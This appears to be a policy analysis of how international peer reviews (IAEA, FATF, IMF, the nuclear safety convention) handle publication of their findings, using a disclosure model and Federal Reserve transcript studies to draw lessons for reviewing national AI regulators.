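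The OSART figures are easier to interpret, because the calendar does list missions without reports. The three first visits without a report are the three most recent, from September 2024 onwards, so their reports may have been unfinished or still inside a waiting period. Delay cannot explain the missing follow-up reports, because some of those visits took place years ago. The 11 follow-up visits were spread over seven countries, including France and the United States, so a general practice of not posting follow-up reports seems more likely than 11 separate objections. Someone living near one of these plants can often read what the first team criticised but not what the second team found when it checked for improvements. The calendar has no reports on physical security reviews in these periods either.

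### What readers learn from a published review

The British mission of 2019 covered 15 regulatory bodies and produced 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions. In January 2024, a follow-up team found that the country had made progress but still needed to recruit and retain specialists and inspectors. A government can publish a finding like this without helping an attacker much, at least when the report omits the number of vacancies at each site.

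A published report also shows readers who did the review and what it covered. The Latvian environment service has posted on its site the IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission* to Latvia in October 2024. The opening pages name the team leader, from the United Kingdom, and reviewers from countries including Slovenia and Lithuania, and list the activities in scope, from medical exposure to radioactive waste. Readers can use this to judge how independent the team was and what it left out. But naming the reviewers means that an official who criticises a neighbouring country's regulator does so in public.

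The IAEA also publishes combined results, which can draw on restricted reports without exposing any one host. According to the IAEA, follow-up missions between 2018 and 2022 checked 669 recommendations and suggestions and closed just under 85 percent of them. The rate ranged from 50 to 98 percent across countries. Most of the items left open concerned matters such as passing national laws, giving regulators enough money and staff, and coordinating the authorities involved. The IAEA does not say which country closed only half, so voters there would have to look for the individual report, which the IAEA would not have released if their government had objected.

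The 2013 guidelines also allow a team to close an item before the work is finished, if the host has made progress and the team is confident that the host will complete it. The 85 percent may therefore include some unfinished work. Readers can identify the items closed on that basis from the full report, but not from the combined figure alone.

### Why agreeing to publish costs the host relatively little

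A host controls when it is reviewed. It can request a mission after passing a new law or filling vacant posts, and the long preparation gives it time to fix some of the problems it has found. It also drafts an action plan before the team arrives, so when the public reads that the regulator lacks inspectors, the minister can reply that recruitment is under way. A new AI regulator could also wait until it had made progress, although the public would then learn about its early failings later.

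The host can also narrow the review. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, limited its 2010 mission to operating reactors, leaving out research reactors among other things, because it believed a full review would be too burdensome. Britain's 2019 mission was its fourth but the first to cover the country's whole system. A government that starts with part of its system can find out what publication is like before it opens up the rest.

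The 2013 guidelines limit this freedom. A host may exclude particular facilities or activities if it explains why, and the report's title and executive summary must reflect the exclusion. The host may not exclude the core topics, which include the regulator's responsibilities, inspections and enforcement. A similar rule for AI reviews might let a government exclude military systems if the report's cover clearly said so, but would not let it exclude the question of whether the civilian regulator has ever used its powers.

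Publication also does less damage to a regulator's reputation when the report contains no grade. IRRS reports list recommendations, suggestions and good practices, and the guidelines warn that the number of each is not a measure for comparing regulators. Newspapers can still count them, but the count depends partly on how much the team examined. A country that opened its whole system to review may receive more recommendations than one that opened a small part, and would then rank lower in a league table despite being more open.

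Publication does not bind the host to act. The national authorities decide whether to carry out the action plan, and the IAEA does not penalize them for leaving a recommendation open. This makes governments more willing to agree to publication, but any pressure to fix the problems has to come from elsewhere, mainly from people who have read the report.

### How a state can keep its weaknesses private

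Each of these features also lets a government avoid public criticism. A government that expects a bad report can decline to invite a team, put off the invitation or exclude the part of its system that worries it most. If the report is still damaging, it can object to publication. The published reports therefore come from countries that were willing to be reviewed and did not object to releasing the results. They probably give too favourable a picture of nuclear regulation worldwide.

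A government that doesn't want its report published may prefer not to invite a review at all. If it invites one and then objects to publication, foreign experts will already have interviewed its staff, and it may have to explain to its parliament why other countries' reports are public and its own is not.

Governments in the European Union can no longer avoid review altogether, because EU law obliges member states to invite an international peer review of their nuclear safety framework at least every ten years. They still have some choice over timing and scope. The IAEA describes IRRS missions as supporting this duty, and the EU has helped to pay for them. Governments' willingness to publish does not depend on the duty, since 11 of the 19 missions in the calendar sample were to countries outside the EU.

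### Confidential debates under the Convention on Nuclear Safety

States also review one another's nuclear safety under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996. Each party writes a report on how it meets its obligations. The other parties read the report, send written questions and discuss the answers at a review meeting, normally held every three years. The process doesn't require foreign regulators to visit the country or interview its inspectors.

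Article 27 of the convention makes the content of the debates confidential. It also preserves each party's right under its own law to protect information, including trade secrets and anything that concerns national security or the physical protection of nuclear sites. If a party shares such information and identifies it as protected, the others must keep it confidential and use it only for the purpose it was shared for. The parties release a public document on the issues discussed and the conclusions reached, but they adopt it by consensus, so any of them can hold up a sentence it dislikes. Many governments publish their own national reports, but outsiders cannot read how other states challenged those reports in the meeting.

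The convention gives other governments much more access than it gives the public, while a restricted IRRS report is closed to the public and most governments. A state that mainly fears embarrassment at home might therefore prefer the convention's approach. If its main concern is what rival governments could learn about its AI developers, a small review team and a restricted report would be safer, provided it could accept the reviewers' nationalities.

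## Publication by default at the FATF

Members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) evaluate one another's systems for stopping money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The reviewed state can argue over the text of its report for months, but it has no right to refuse publication.

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI developers, both belong to the FATF and so already accept publication by default for their financial systems. The FATF (2026) published a report on the United States after a visit in March 2026. Neither government has agreed to anything similar for AI, where both might feel they have more to lose. Still, their FATF membership shows that large powers, as well as small and unusually open countries, can accept publication by default.

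### Ratings for laws and for results

A mutual evaluation rates a country's technical compliance and its effectiveness separately. For technical compliance, assessors check whether the country has the laws, regulations and institutions that the FATF's 40 Recommendations call for, and rate its compliance with each Recommendation on a scale from compliant to non-compliant. For effectiveness, they rate the country's results in 11 areas as high, substantial, moderate or low. Evaluations used to focus mainly on laws, but according to the FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, experience showed that having laws was not enough, and the main focus is now on results.

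Türkiye's latest evaluation shows how far compliance and results can diverge. Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry rules out gray-list risk after FATF review* reported in September 2026 that the country was rated compliant or largely compliant with 38 of the 40 Recommendations, but that its results were rated substantial in only 3 of the 11 areas and moderate in the other 8. A review of AI oversight that rated only legislation could give top marks to a country whose regulator had never used its powers.

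The burden is on the reviewed state to prove to assessors that its system works. A supervisor that claims to punish careless banks must therefore produce cases and statistics, although it may redact documents where necessary.

Under this burden of proof, secrecy hurts a country's rating. Suppose an AI regulator said it had once stopped the release of a dangerous model, but refused to show the reviewers anything about the case. Under the FATF's approach, the regulator would struggle to get credit for this. The public would then see a poor rating, perhaps without learning that the regulator had done better than the rating suggested.

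### From first draft to adoption

The FATF usually sends five or six experts, including specialists in law, finance and law enforcement. The reviewed state has no say in choosing them. They spend about 13 to 16 working days in the country, and the Plenary, the meeting of all members, discusses their report at least 29 weeks later. The table shows how the FATF's October 2024 procedures, since amended, divide up that time.

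| Weeks before the Plenary | What happens | Who can read the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Assessors send a first draft with proposed ratings. The state has four weeks to comment | Reviewed state |
| 16 | Assessors send a second draft, with three weeks for comments | Reviewed state and, normally, three outside reviewers |
| 9 | Assessors and officials meet face to face for a day and a half | As above |
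| 6 | The revised draft goes out with the state's and the reviewers' comments. Delegations have two weeks to respond | All members, associate members and observers |
| 2 | The FATF circulates a list of issues for debate, usually five and at most seven | As above |
| 0 | The Plenary debates the report for three or four hours and decides whether to adopt it | As above |

The outside reviewers come from different countries than the assessors. They check the second draft for quality and consistency with earlier evaluations, but they cannot change it. With each draft, the assessors are supposed to tell the state which of its evidence they used, which they did not, and why. They should also say clearly where they are unwilling to change their minds.

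The draft should be close to final by the face-to-face meeting, with only a few disagreements left. One or both chairs of the FATF's Evaluations and Compliance Group, which prepares the Plenary's debate, usually attend. The assessors then decide what to change.

At the Plenary, the assessors' draft stands unless the members reach a consensus to change it, and the reviewed state has no vote. A government that wants a better rating therefore has to persuade the other members, and a few unconvinced delegations can keep a harsh rating in place. The same rule makes an overly lenient rating hard to correct, since a few delegations friendly to the reviewed state could block a downgrade.

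### The last check before publication

After adoption, FATF staff have a week to make the agreed changes and send the report to the reviewed state. The state then has two weeks to confirm that the report is accurate and point out typing errors. Next, the FATF circulates the report to observers and the more than 200 jurisdictions in its global network, which have two weeks to raise any serious problem with its quality or consistency. If nobody does, the FATF normally publishes the report within six weeks of adoption.

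To hold up publication, at least two of these parties must raise the same specific concern in writing before the deadline, and at least one of them must have taken part in adopting the report. The concern must be serious enough to damage the credibility of the FATF as a whole. Ratings that clearly contradict the analysis would qualify, as would credit for laws that are not yet in force. The chairs of the Evaluations and Compliance Group review the concern first, and then the whole group does. If the group finds it serious enough, it goes to the Plenary. A late concern may have to wait for the group's next meeting, which could delay the report by several months.

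The reviewed state does not count as one of the two parties. If it did, it would need only one friendly government to stall any report it disliked. The procedures do not stop it from asking two allies to object, but the allies would have to present the complaint as a serious flaw in the report. If the FATF rejected the complaint, the report would still be published.

Recent reports have taken longer than six weeks to publish. The FATF (2026) adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February, and its public ratings table (FATF, 2026) dates them April and May. The APG (2025), the FATF's partner body for Asia and the Pacific, gives the dates for Malaysia. Anadolu Ajansı's *Hazine ve Maliye Bakanlığı* shows that the report on Türkiye was online by 23 September.

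| Country | Adopted | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | October 2025 | December 2025 | About two months |
| Austria and Italy | February 2026 | April 2026 | 7 to 11 weeks |
| Singapore | February 2026 | May 2026 | About 12 weeks |
| Türkiye | June 2026 | By 23 September 2026 | At most about 14 weeks |

The delay for Türkiye was planned. When the June Plenary closed, before any government could have objected during the final check, the FATF (2026) announced that the reports on Türkiye and Canada would appear in September or October. The IMF usually publishes much faster even though its members may refuse publication, so removing a government's veto does not by itself make publication quick.

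The findings are even older by the time the public reads them. According to the FATF (2026), the visit to Canada took place in November 2025, about ten months before the earliest planned publication date.

### What happens if a state blocks publication

A FATF member can do little to stop the FATF from posting an evaluation report on the FATF website. But regional bodies, the IMF and the World Bank also carry out these evaluations. The FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* says they should use the same or similar procedures, yet the IMF needs a member's consent to publish.

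The FATF refers any country that does not allow timely publication to its International Co-operation Review Group, because it holds that failure to publish "casts serious uncertainty" on whether the country meets the standards. The threat of referral probably matters most for evaluations that other bodies conduct. The FATF also refers countries that stay out of both the FATF and its regional bodies, so a government that dislikes publicity can't avoid it by declining to be reviewed, as it can at the IAEA.

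Referral does not always lead to active review. The group gives priority to countries that meet any one of three conditions:

- They are FATF members.
- They are high-income countries with more than two banks.
- They have more than $10 billion in broad money, which is roughly cash plus bank deposits.

The group can exempt a least developed country that passes the $10 billion mark if it agrees that the country poses no significant risk. Other countries wait in a pool, although the group can call them up at any time. A small, poor country that blocks its report therefore faces a weaker threat than a financial centre does.

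The usual route from active review to public listing has several stages:

1. The country normally has 12 months to deal with the main problems.
2. If it does not do enough, the group draws up a revised plan with deadlines and asks the country's political leaders to commit to it. Once the Plenary adopts the plan, the FATF publicly names the country as being under increased monitoring. This is the "grey list".
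3. If the leaders refuse to commit, or progress is too slow, the FATF asks its members to tell their banks to take extra care with the country.
4. If that fails too, the FATF may call for countermeasures. Its "black list" names the countries subject to a call for action.

A country leaves the grey list after it completes its plan and a visit, normally lasting two days, confirms that the reforms are in place. In June 2026 the FATF removed Algeria and Namibia and added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq. Governments fear listing because it can make foreign banks and investors warier, but the process is slow and the decisions are political. Each public statement needs consensus in the Plenary, so a country with allies there might avoid one.

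The pressure can also do harm. The Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *Key Outcomes from the June 2025 FATF Plenary Impacting Civil Society* notes that much of the documented suppression of non-profit organisations happens during follow-up and grey-listing, when governments are trying to show results. The coalition speaks for non-profits, but the FATF was concerned enough to adopt new procedures against such unintended consequences in June 2025. A government anxious about its AI rating might likewise crack down on small developers or academic researchers because they are easier targets than large companies.

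The same text can fall under both the FATF's publication rule and the IMF's. The IMF and World Bank can turn the executive summary of a FATF report into one of their own reports on standards and codes, keeping the substantive text the same. If a government refused to let the IMF publish the IMF version, people could still read the original on the FATF's website.

### From summaries to full reports

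In the 1990s the FATF normally published only summaries of mutual evaluations, in its annual reports. Publishing the full text became normal in the third round, which began in the mid-2000s. The FATF's list of documents on Belgium includes the annual report for 1997–98, an evaluation from June 2005, and later updates on what the government had done about its deficiencies.

The purposes of the current round help explain why summaries would no longer be enough. In an early version of the round's procedures, the FATF (2022) says that evaluations should alert governments and the private sector to areas that need strengthening, and that follow-up should apply "sufficient peer pressure and accountability". A bank needs the detail behind a rating to decide how closely to check payments from a country, and other governments need it to judge whether assessors treated every country alike. There may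 have been other reasons for the original decision to publish in full.

Publication now also lets outsiders ask whether a government has done what it was told to do by the deadline. According to the FATF (2022), countries have three years after an evaluation to fix their deficiencies, and the whole round should take six years, which is shorter than before.

### What a fifth-round report reveals

The fifth round began in 2024, and the FATF published its first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in December 2025. Belgium's laws largely met the standards, but its report is frank about how the authorities apply them. A summary by the AMLP Forum, which follows money-laundering regulation, lists these weaknesses:

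- A shortage of resources limits investigations and prosecutions.
- Supervision is uneven, and the authorities make limited use of sanctions.
- The financial intelligence unit, which analyses reports of suspicious transactions, lacks adequate technology.
- Records of who really owns companies contain gaps.

Most of these have an obvious counterpart in AI oversight, such as a regulator that has too few investigators, rarely uses its penalties or cannot run its own tests on a model. Belgium had to accept publication of such findings about its authorities. Malaysia's report states just as directly that the country has trouble turning money-laundering investigations into prosecutions and convictions.

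Readers can also compare countries, which the IAEA discourages. The FATF's ratings table of May 2026 covers seven countries. In the first six of the 11 areas of effectiveness, they received 42 ratings, of which 4 were high, 20 substantial, 18 moderate and none low. Latvia received three of the four high ratings. Newspapers can easily use a table like this, and because it comes from the FATF, a government that does badly can't dismiss it as a miscount by journalists.

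Governments present their results favourably. Mothership (2026) reported a joint statement in which Singapore's monetary authority and two ministries stressed that the country had improved since 2016 even though the standards had become tougher. Singapore was rated substantial in seven areas and moderate in four. Türkiye's finance ministry emphasised that the country was in no danger of returning to the grey list. Anyone could check each government's account against the full report.

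The FATF prepares its own press release and a short plain-English summary for each report. The reviewed state may look at both before publication, but the FATF remains responsible for the wording. The FATF and the state plan the release date together, and either can give selected journalists a copy up to a week early.

### What the FATF keeps confidential

The reviewed state cannot veto publication of the findings, but it can block release of the evidence behind them. Its written submissions, answers to questions and descriptions of risks remain confidential unless both the state and the FATF agree to release them. If another person or body produced a document, they may have to agree too. The same rule covers the assessors' working papers, the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the debates. An annex to the published report lists the information sources that assessors used to choose their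 areas of focus.

Before assessors see any confidential material, they should sign an agreement to protect it and disclose any possible bias or conflict of interest. They may use the material only for the evaluation. Interpreters work under the same confidentiality rules, and the reviewed state is supposed to prevent anyone from using listening or recording devices in meetings. Assessors can speak to companies without officials present, and where relevant they also meet intelligence or security services. The FATF can therefore publish reviews that draw partly on conversations with secretive agencies.

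The FATF's procedures say that it will take care to keep confidential information out of published reports, but they have no equivalent of the IMF's tests for deletions. In practice, the reviewed state can point out sensitive passages in the first two drafts. It needs to do so early, because dozens of governments can read the draft six weeks before the Plenary, and many more receive the adopted text during the final check.

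The FATF publishes less about follow-up than about the original evaluation, and the amount depends on the country's ratings. Countries with good ratings go into "regular follow-up" and report on their own progress after three years. Other members receive this report but do not normally analyse it. The FATF publishes only the analysis of changes to laws and other technical requirements. A country can post further updates on its own website and ask the FATF to link to them.

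Countries with weaker ratings go into "enhanced follow-up", in which experts from other members check their progress and the FATF publishes the experts' report. The public therefore gets less independent information about whether a well-rated country kept its promises. Focusing on weaker-rated countries may be a sensible use of scarce experts, but it gives governments another reason to fight for good ratings.

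### Bargaining, preparation and pressure

Under the October 2024 procedures, a country enters enhanced follow-up if it has moderate ratings in six or more areas or a low rating in at least one. Türkiye, with eight moderate ratings, exceeds the threshold, while Singapore has only four. For a country with six, raising one rating from moderate to substantial could mean lighter checks and less publicity three years later. Governments would care about their ratings anyway, but such thresholds give them a specific result to bargain for.

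Outsiders cannot tell how often such bargaining succeeds, because the drafts are confidential. None of the 42 ratings in the May table is low, and neither Singapore nor Türkiye received a low rating in any of the 11 areas. This is equally consistent with assessors avoiding a rating that has automatic consequences and with these countries having reasonably good systems. A count of the ratings that changed between the first draft and the final report would help settle the matter, and the FATF could publish one without revealing confidential evidence. The IMF already publishes statistics on the changes its members request.

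States also have plenty of time to prepare. They agree on a broad timetable at least 18 months before the Plenary and fix the dates of the visit about seven months ahead. A new law counts towards the ratings if it is in force by the end of the visit, so governments have good reason to pass new laws quickly.

Companies prepare too. FinTech Global's *Malaysia’s AML reforms under the FATF spotlight in 2025* reports a claim by Moody's that Malaysian financial firms stepped up their preparations in 2024 and 2025. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence because Moody's sells compliance services.

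Preparing for an assessment does harm only if the activity stops when the assessors leave. A law passed to impress them still binds people afterwards. Ratings for results are harder to improve at the last minute, because assessors look for completed cases and statistics. Singapore's evaluation covered 2020 to July 2025. The FATF can also reopen the matter if a country's performance later drops significantly. A new AI regulator would have no such record of cases and statistics, so reviewers might find it hard to distinguish steady work from a burst of inspections before their visit.

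Diplomatic pressure is most likely to work before the draft reaches the Plenary, where the need for consensus protects the assessors' text. Until then, the assessors can soften the text on their own authority, and the reviewed state can press its case in two rounds of comments and a private meeting. Every member has to supply experts for evaluations, and an assessor's own government will eventually be reviewed. This could encourage fairness, or it could make assessors reluctant to offend a country that may soon send experts to evaluate their own.

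A state might also try to delay adoption by missing deadlines or withholding information. The FATF can postpone the report and publicise the delay, and its president can write to the responsible minister. If postponement is impractical, the assessors finish the report with the information they have. Since the state has to prove that it meets the FATF's standards, the missing evidence would probably lower its ratings.

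## How publication affects what states and reviewers say

Publication can make a peer review less candid in three ways. A state may conceal a weakness from the reviewers. Reviewers who find the weakness may describe it more gently than they would in private. Or they may describe it bluntly in a draft, and the reviewed state may then get the passage removed before the members adopt the report.

Suppose an AI regulator employs nobody who can judge a developer's safety tests. If its officials conceal this, the reviewers may not find out, and the government gets no advice on how to fix it. If the reviewers soften the point, they might advise the regulator to keep building its technical capacity, which would be good advice for nearly any regulator. If the state negotiates the removal of the passage, its officials still know about the problem and can work on it, but readers of the final report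 won't learn about it.

These losses need different remedies. Private interviews with developers would help reviewers discover the missing expertise, but would not make a timid reviewer more willing to write about it. Under the FATF's rule, a draft stands unless members agree to change it. That protects blunt passages only if someone has included them in the draft.

### A model of the decision to disclose

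A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how a state might decide whether to tell reviewers about a weakness. Disclosing it brings advice worth *b*. The review body publishes the weakness with probability *p*, and publication causes the state harm *c*, such as embarrassment or lost investment. If the state conceals the weakness, the reviewers still find it with probability *q*, in which case the state faces an extra penalty *d* for hiding it.

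A state that discloses can expect *b* − *pc*. A state that conceals and gets away with it gains nothing and loses nothing. If the reviewers catch it, it receives the same advice and runs the same risk of publication, but it also pays *d*. On average, then, concealment is worth *q*(*b* − *pc* − *d*). Subtracting this from the value of disclosure shows that the state does better to disclose when:

(1 − *q*)(*b* − *pc*) + *qd* > 0

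The first term covers cases in which the reviewers would have missed the weakness if the state had not disclosed it. The second is the penalty the state avoids by disclosing it.

In this example, the advice is worth 10 to the state and the harm from publication is 40. With near-certain publication (*p* = 0.95), disclosure leaves the state 28 worse off than if nobody had noticed the weakness. If the reviewers would find half of all hidden weaknesses and the penalty is 10, the sum is −9 and the state conceals. The table shows how other values change its decision.

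| Case | *p* | *q* | *d* | Sum | The state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.5 | 10 | −9 | Conceals |
| Publication is unlikely | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | Discloses |
| Reviewers find more | 0.95 | 0.8 | 10 | 2.4 | Discloses |
| The penalty is larger | 0.95 | 0.5 | 30 | 1 | Discloses |
| Reviewers find more and the penalty is larger | 0.95 | 0.8 | 30 | 18.4 | Discloses |

A review body can therefore encourage states to be open in three ways. It can make publication less likely, get better at finding what states hide, or attach heavier consequences to concealment. The last two allow it to keep publishing nearly everything.

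Lowering the chance of publication is the simplest way to encourage disclosure. With the other starting values unchanged, the state does better by disclosing once *p* falls below 0.5, so it does not need a guarantee of secrecy. It does need to believe the promise of confidentiality, though. If officials expect a confidential annex to leak, *p* is their own estimate of the chance of a leak.

How well reviewers detect hidden weaknesses depends on what they can see and whom they can question. An AI regulator might conceal that it has never asked a developer for test results, but the developer would know. At the starting penalty, reviewers would have to find about three in four hidden weaknesses before the state preferred to disclose them.

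The penalty need not be a fine. The FATF's burden of proof also penalizes states, because a state that offers no evidence of results can expect a poor rating. But a penalty does little to deter states from hiding weaknesses if reviewers seldom find them. If reviewers found only one hidden weakness in ten, *d* would have to exceed 252, more than six times the loss from publication.

Softer wording by the reviewers can also make the state more candid. If the state expected the reviewers to word the finding gently, publication might harm it by only 20 instead of 40. The sum would then be 0.5, and the state would slightly prefer to disclose. The reviewers can therefore learn more, though the published report conveys less of what they learned.

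### What the model leaves out

The model treats the state as a single person, but a regulator and its minister may want different things. A regulator short of engineers may welcome publicity about the shortage, since the finding could help it win money from the finance ministry, so *c* might be negative for its staff. Whatever the publication rule, they may tell reviewers things the minister would prefer to keep quiet.

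The state in the model also cannot refuse the review or narrow its scope, although an IAEA host can do both. Nor does it respond to a heavier penalty *d* by hiding things more carefully, which would lower *q*.

The model assumes that only publication causes harm, although a rival government that reads a restricted report could do damage too. It also treats the value of the advice as fixed, even though a minister may act on it sooner when voters know about it. Finally, it assumes that reviewers write down whatever they learn, so it covers only concealment and leaves out softening and negotiation.

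### Why publicity might silence people or make them careful

The argument that people speak more freely in private is old. James Madison thought the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787 succeeded partly because it met in secret, since full publicity would have made members more reluctant to say what they thought. In 1993 Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan opposed publishing transcripts of the US central bank's meetings for a similar reason. He told Congress that members had to be free to try out "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions".

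Economists have modeled this worry as "career concerns", in which people care about both making the right decision and looking competent. In the model in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008), committee members may hold back an unpopular opinion if outsiders will eventually read it, because they fear looking uninformed. Andrea Prat had shown in 2005 that experts who are unsure of their own ability have more reason to conform when others can see what they do. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) discusses both this result and the opposite one, that experts who know how good they are may exaggerate their disagreement to stand out.

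A first-time reviewer from a small AI regulator would probably be in the unsure group. Without a detailed standard to cite, they could easily wonder whether a harsh judgement was fair and defer to the team leader.

The same body of theory also offers an argument for publication. People work harder when outsiders can judge their work more precisely, which Hansen and colleagues call the discipline effect. A reviewer who knows that the ministry, the developers and the press will all read a claim has good reason to check it. In a confidential report, a sloppy claim may go uncorrected because the people who could refute it never see it.

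If this kind of care helped reviewers find more weaknesses, it would also change the state's choice in the model. If publication led them to find 75 percent of hidden weaknesses instead of 50 percent, the sum would rise from −9 to 0.5, and the state would disclose even if publication were almost certain. Evidence is therefore needed to determine whether publicity does more to silence people or to make them careful.

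### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best-known evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates. When every seat is filled, seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks take part in its discussions, but only 12 of these 19 people vote at a time.

Staff had recorded the meetings since the 1970s to help them write minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve disclosed that typed transcripts had survived. It soon agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to future meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said when they expected the public to read them.

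Meade and Stasavage studied meetings from 1989 to 1997. At each meeting, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members responded, and then the committee voted. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree aloud with the proposal, even after allowing for economic conditions and the staff's inflation forecasts. But they were no less likely to vote against it, and their votes had always been public. That makes it more likely that the transcripts caused the change in what members said, since if members had really agreed more, their votes should have changed too.

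Open disagreement was uncommon to begin with. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, first reported that 28 percent of voting members' statements and 34 percent of non-voters' opposed Greenspan's proposed rate in those years. After two economists pointed out an error, Meade cut the figures to 11.8 and 19.3 percent. Voters still disagreed aloud more often than they dissented in the official vote (7.5 percent of the time). Meade's correction does not mention the 2008 study, so it leaves open whether that study's data had the same problem.

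A newer study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), covers a much longer period, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. It counts members as disagreeing if they wanted an interest rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the chair's. Governors disagreed 29 percent of the time before the change. Afterwards their disagreement rate was about 10 percentage points lower, while the presidents' rate fell by only 2 to 4 points. The economy also changed over those decades, and the researchers could control for this only imperfectly.

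### Longer speeches, fewer questions

Hansen and colleagues looked at how members talked as well as whether they disagreed. They compared the four years before the change with the four years after it, using the 19 members serving when it happened. They analysed the discussion of the economy separately from the discussion of the interest rate decision, because members could prepare for the first but had to react to Greenspan in the second.

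| Average change per member | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Up 10 percent (weak evidence) | Up 30 percent |
| Separate statements | No clear change | Down 16 percent |
| Questions | No clear change | Down 29 percent |
| Numbers cited | Up 53 percent | Up 45 percent |

Members brought more figures, gave longer speeches and had less back-and-forth. Some of the drop in short statements may be due to editing, because the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly for readability after 1993. Hansen and colleagues also used the topics each member raised to estimate how likely that member was to be dissenting. On this measure, they found no clear change in the average member's willingness to dissent, unlike Meade and Stasavage.

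They then compared newer members with veterans to separate the effect of publicity from everything else that was changing. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more. After the change, newer members cited more numbers and covered a wider range of topics than veterans did in the discussion of the economy. In the discussion of interest rates, newer members spoke up less often, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Publicity seems to have made them both better prepared and more conformist.

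Hansen and colleagues tried to compare the benefit of better preparation with the harm from conformity by measuring how much each member's topics influenced what colleagues, particularly Greenspan, went on to discuss. Newer members became more influential after 1993, and the researchers concluded that the benefit was at least as large as the harm. The inference is reasonable, but a member can get colleagues to discuss a topic without being right about it.

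### Whether less disagreement meant worse decisions

Iaryczower and colleagues tested the decisions more directly by estimating how often each member recommended the right policy. Their statistical model of voting accounted for members' private information, personal leanings and concern for their reputations. Publicity gave members more reason not to disagree, but it still improved their recommendations on average over the whole period. Recommendations got better in recessions and worse in booms. The overall improvement came mainly because members hid their own leanings towards high or low rates to look competent and unbiased.

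This result depends on many modelling assumptions, including that the economy is in either a good or a bad state. Still, it is a reason not to treat every disagreement left out of a published report as a loss of candor, since some of the opinions a reviewer withholds may be prejudices about the country under review.

Publicity also led the regional presidents to pay more attention to conditions in their own regions. Iaryczower and colleagues found a link between high unemployment in a president's region and support for lower rates that was clear on all their measures only after the change. Reviewers might also try to please an audience at home. An official whose government had just passed a strict AI law could be tempted to criticise another country for lacking one, knowing that newspapers at home would report it.

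Dissent can have consequences even when it is confidential. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2026) found that FOMC members who dissented at meetings from 1966 to 1990, when members still thought their words were private, had much less influence on policy at later meetings. Reviewers in a confidential peer review would face similar pressures, since the reviewed state would still read the report.

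People can also move frank conversations off the record. Before each FOMC meeting, Greenspan visited the other governors individually to explain which way the decision was leaning. Hansen and colleagues doubt that such talks explain their results, because the results grew stronger when they looked only at the regional presidents, who worked in other cities. A peer review would offer more opportunities for private conversations, since officials and reviewers spend days together. If officials admit a problem only in private, reviewers may understand the regulator well but have nothing they can cite.

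### Self-censorship at the IMF

IMF staff more closely resemble peer reviewers, because the governments they write about will read their reports. In 2011 the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which assesses the IMF's work, examined why the IMF had given so little warning of the 2008 financial crisis. It blamed many things, including groupthink, weak analysis and departments that did not share information. It did not consider political pressure a major cause, with the possible exception of self-censorship.

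Many IMF staff believed there were limits to how far they could criticise the IMF's largest shareholders, and they expected their managers to side with the government in a dispute. In rare cases, governments had asked the IMF to replace a member of a country team, and staff throughout the organisation knew about this. Some senior staff thought that expressing strongly contrarian views could ruin a career.

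Staff softened their reports partly on their own initiative and partly under pressure. Those who worked on the United States described no overt pressure to change their messages, but officials in some other large advanced economies pushed hard for milder text. One economist said the concluding meetings with a large country "were really just negotiation sessions on language". Teams felt freer to be blunt about smaller economies.

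Publication may have added to this, but the evaluators mostly blamed deference to powerful members. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Area Department Survey of Staff* reproduces a 2009 survey of a department that covered some of the worst-hit countries. In it, one employee did complain of having no incentive "to be too critical, especially publicly". The same employee also wanted more support from management and less pressure to keep governments happy, neither of which would have come from keeping the reports secret.

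In their response to the evaluation (IMF 2011), IMF staff disputed part of the diagnosis, saying they had mentioned many of the weaknesses in the British and American economies but had misjudged how much these mattered to the wider system. If they were right, some warnings were missing because of honest mistakes that no publication rule would have prevented.

### What governments and staff told the IMF

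For its 2024 review of publication policy, the IMF surveyed the people who write its reports and those who receive them. Starting in June 2023, it sent questionnaires to 148 mission chiefs (74 percent responded), 190 national authorities (39 percent) and 24 Board directors (88 percent).

It asked the mission chiefs what had constrained their ability to draft a candid report:

| Possible constraint | At least slightly | More than slightly |
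|---|---|---|
| Sensitive issues in a vulnerable economy | 48 percent | 17 percent |
| The need to stay on good terms with the government | 47 percent | 15 percent |
| The expectation of publication | 29 percent | 8 percent |
| The risk of leaks | 19 percent | 5 percent |
| Worries about an IMF loan | 14 percent | 1 percent |

Publication constrained some mission chiefs, but more felt constrained by the need to get on with the government, which would exist under any publication rule. The categories overlap, since a sensitive issue is presumably more awkward when the public will read about it. Publication also seemed to matter more for powerful countries. Among the 11 mission chiefs who covered G20 members, 45 percent said it had constrained them, compared with 28 percent of the others. With so few G20 respondents, one or two different answers would change the result, but the difference fits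 what the evaluators had heard in 2011.

Governments were more likely than IMF mission chiefs to say that reports had been softened. Of the authorities that responded, 48 percent said domestic political sensitivities had watered down the messages at least slightly, while 26 percent of mission chiefs said pressure from authorities or directors had done so. The two groups were asked different questions, and self-censorship could explain much of the gap, because a mission chief who avoids a delicate subject without being told to has not been pressured. Only 39 percent of authorities replied, and they may not be typical.

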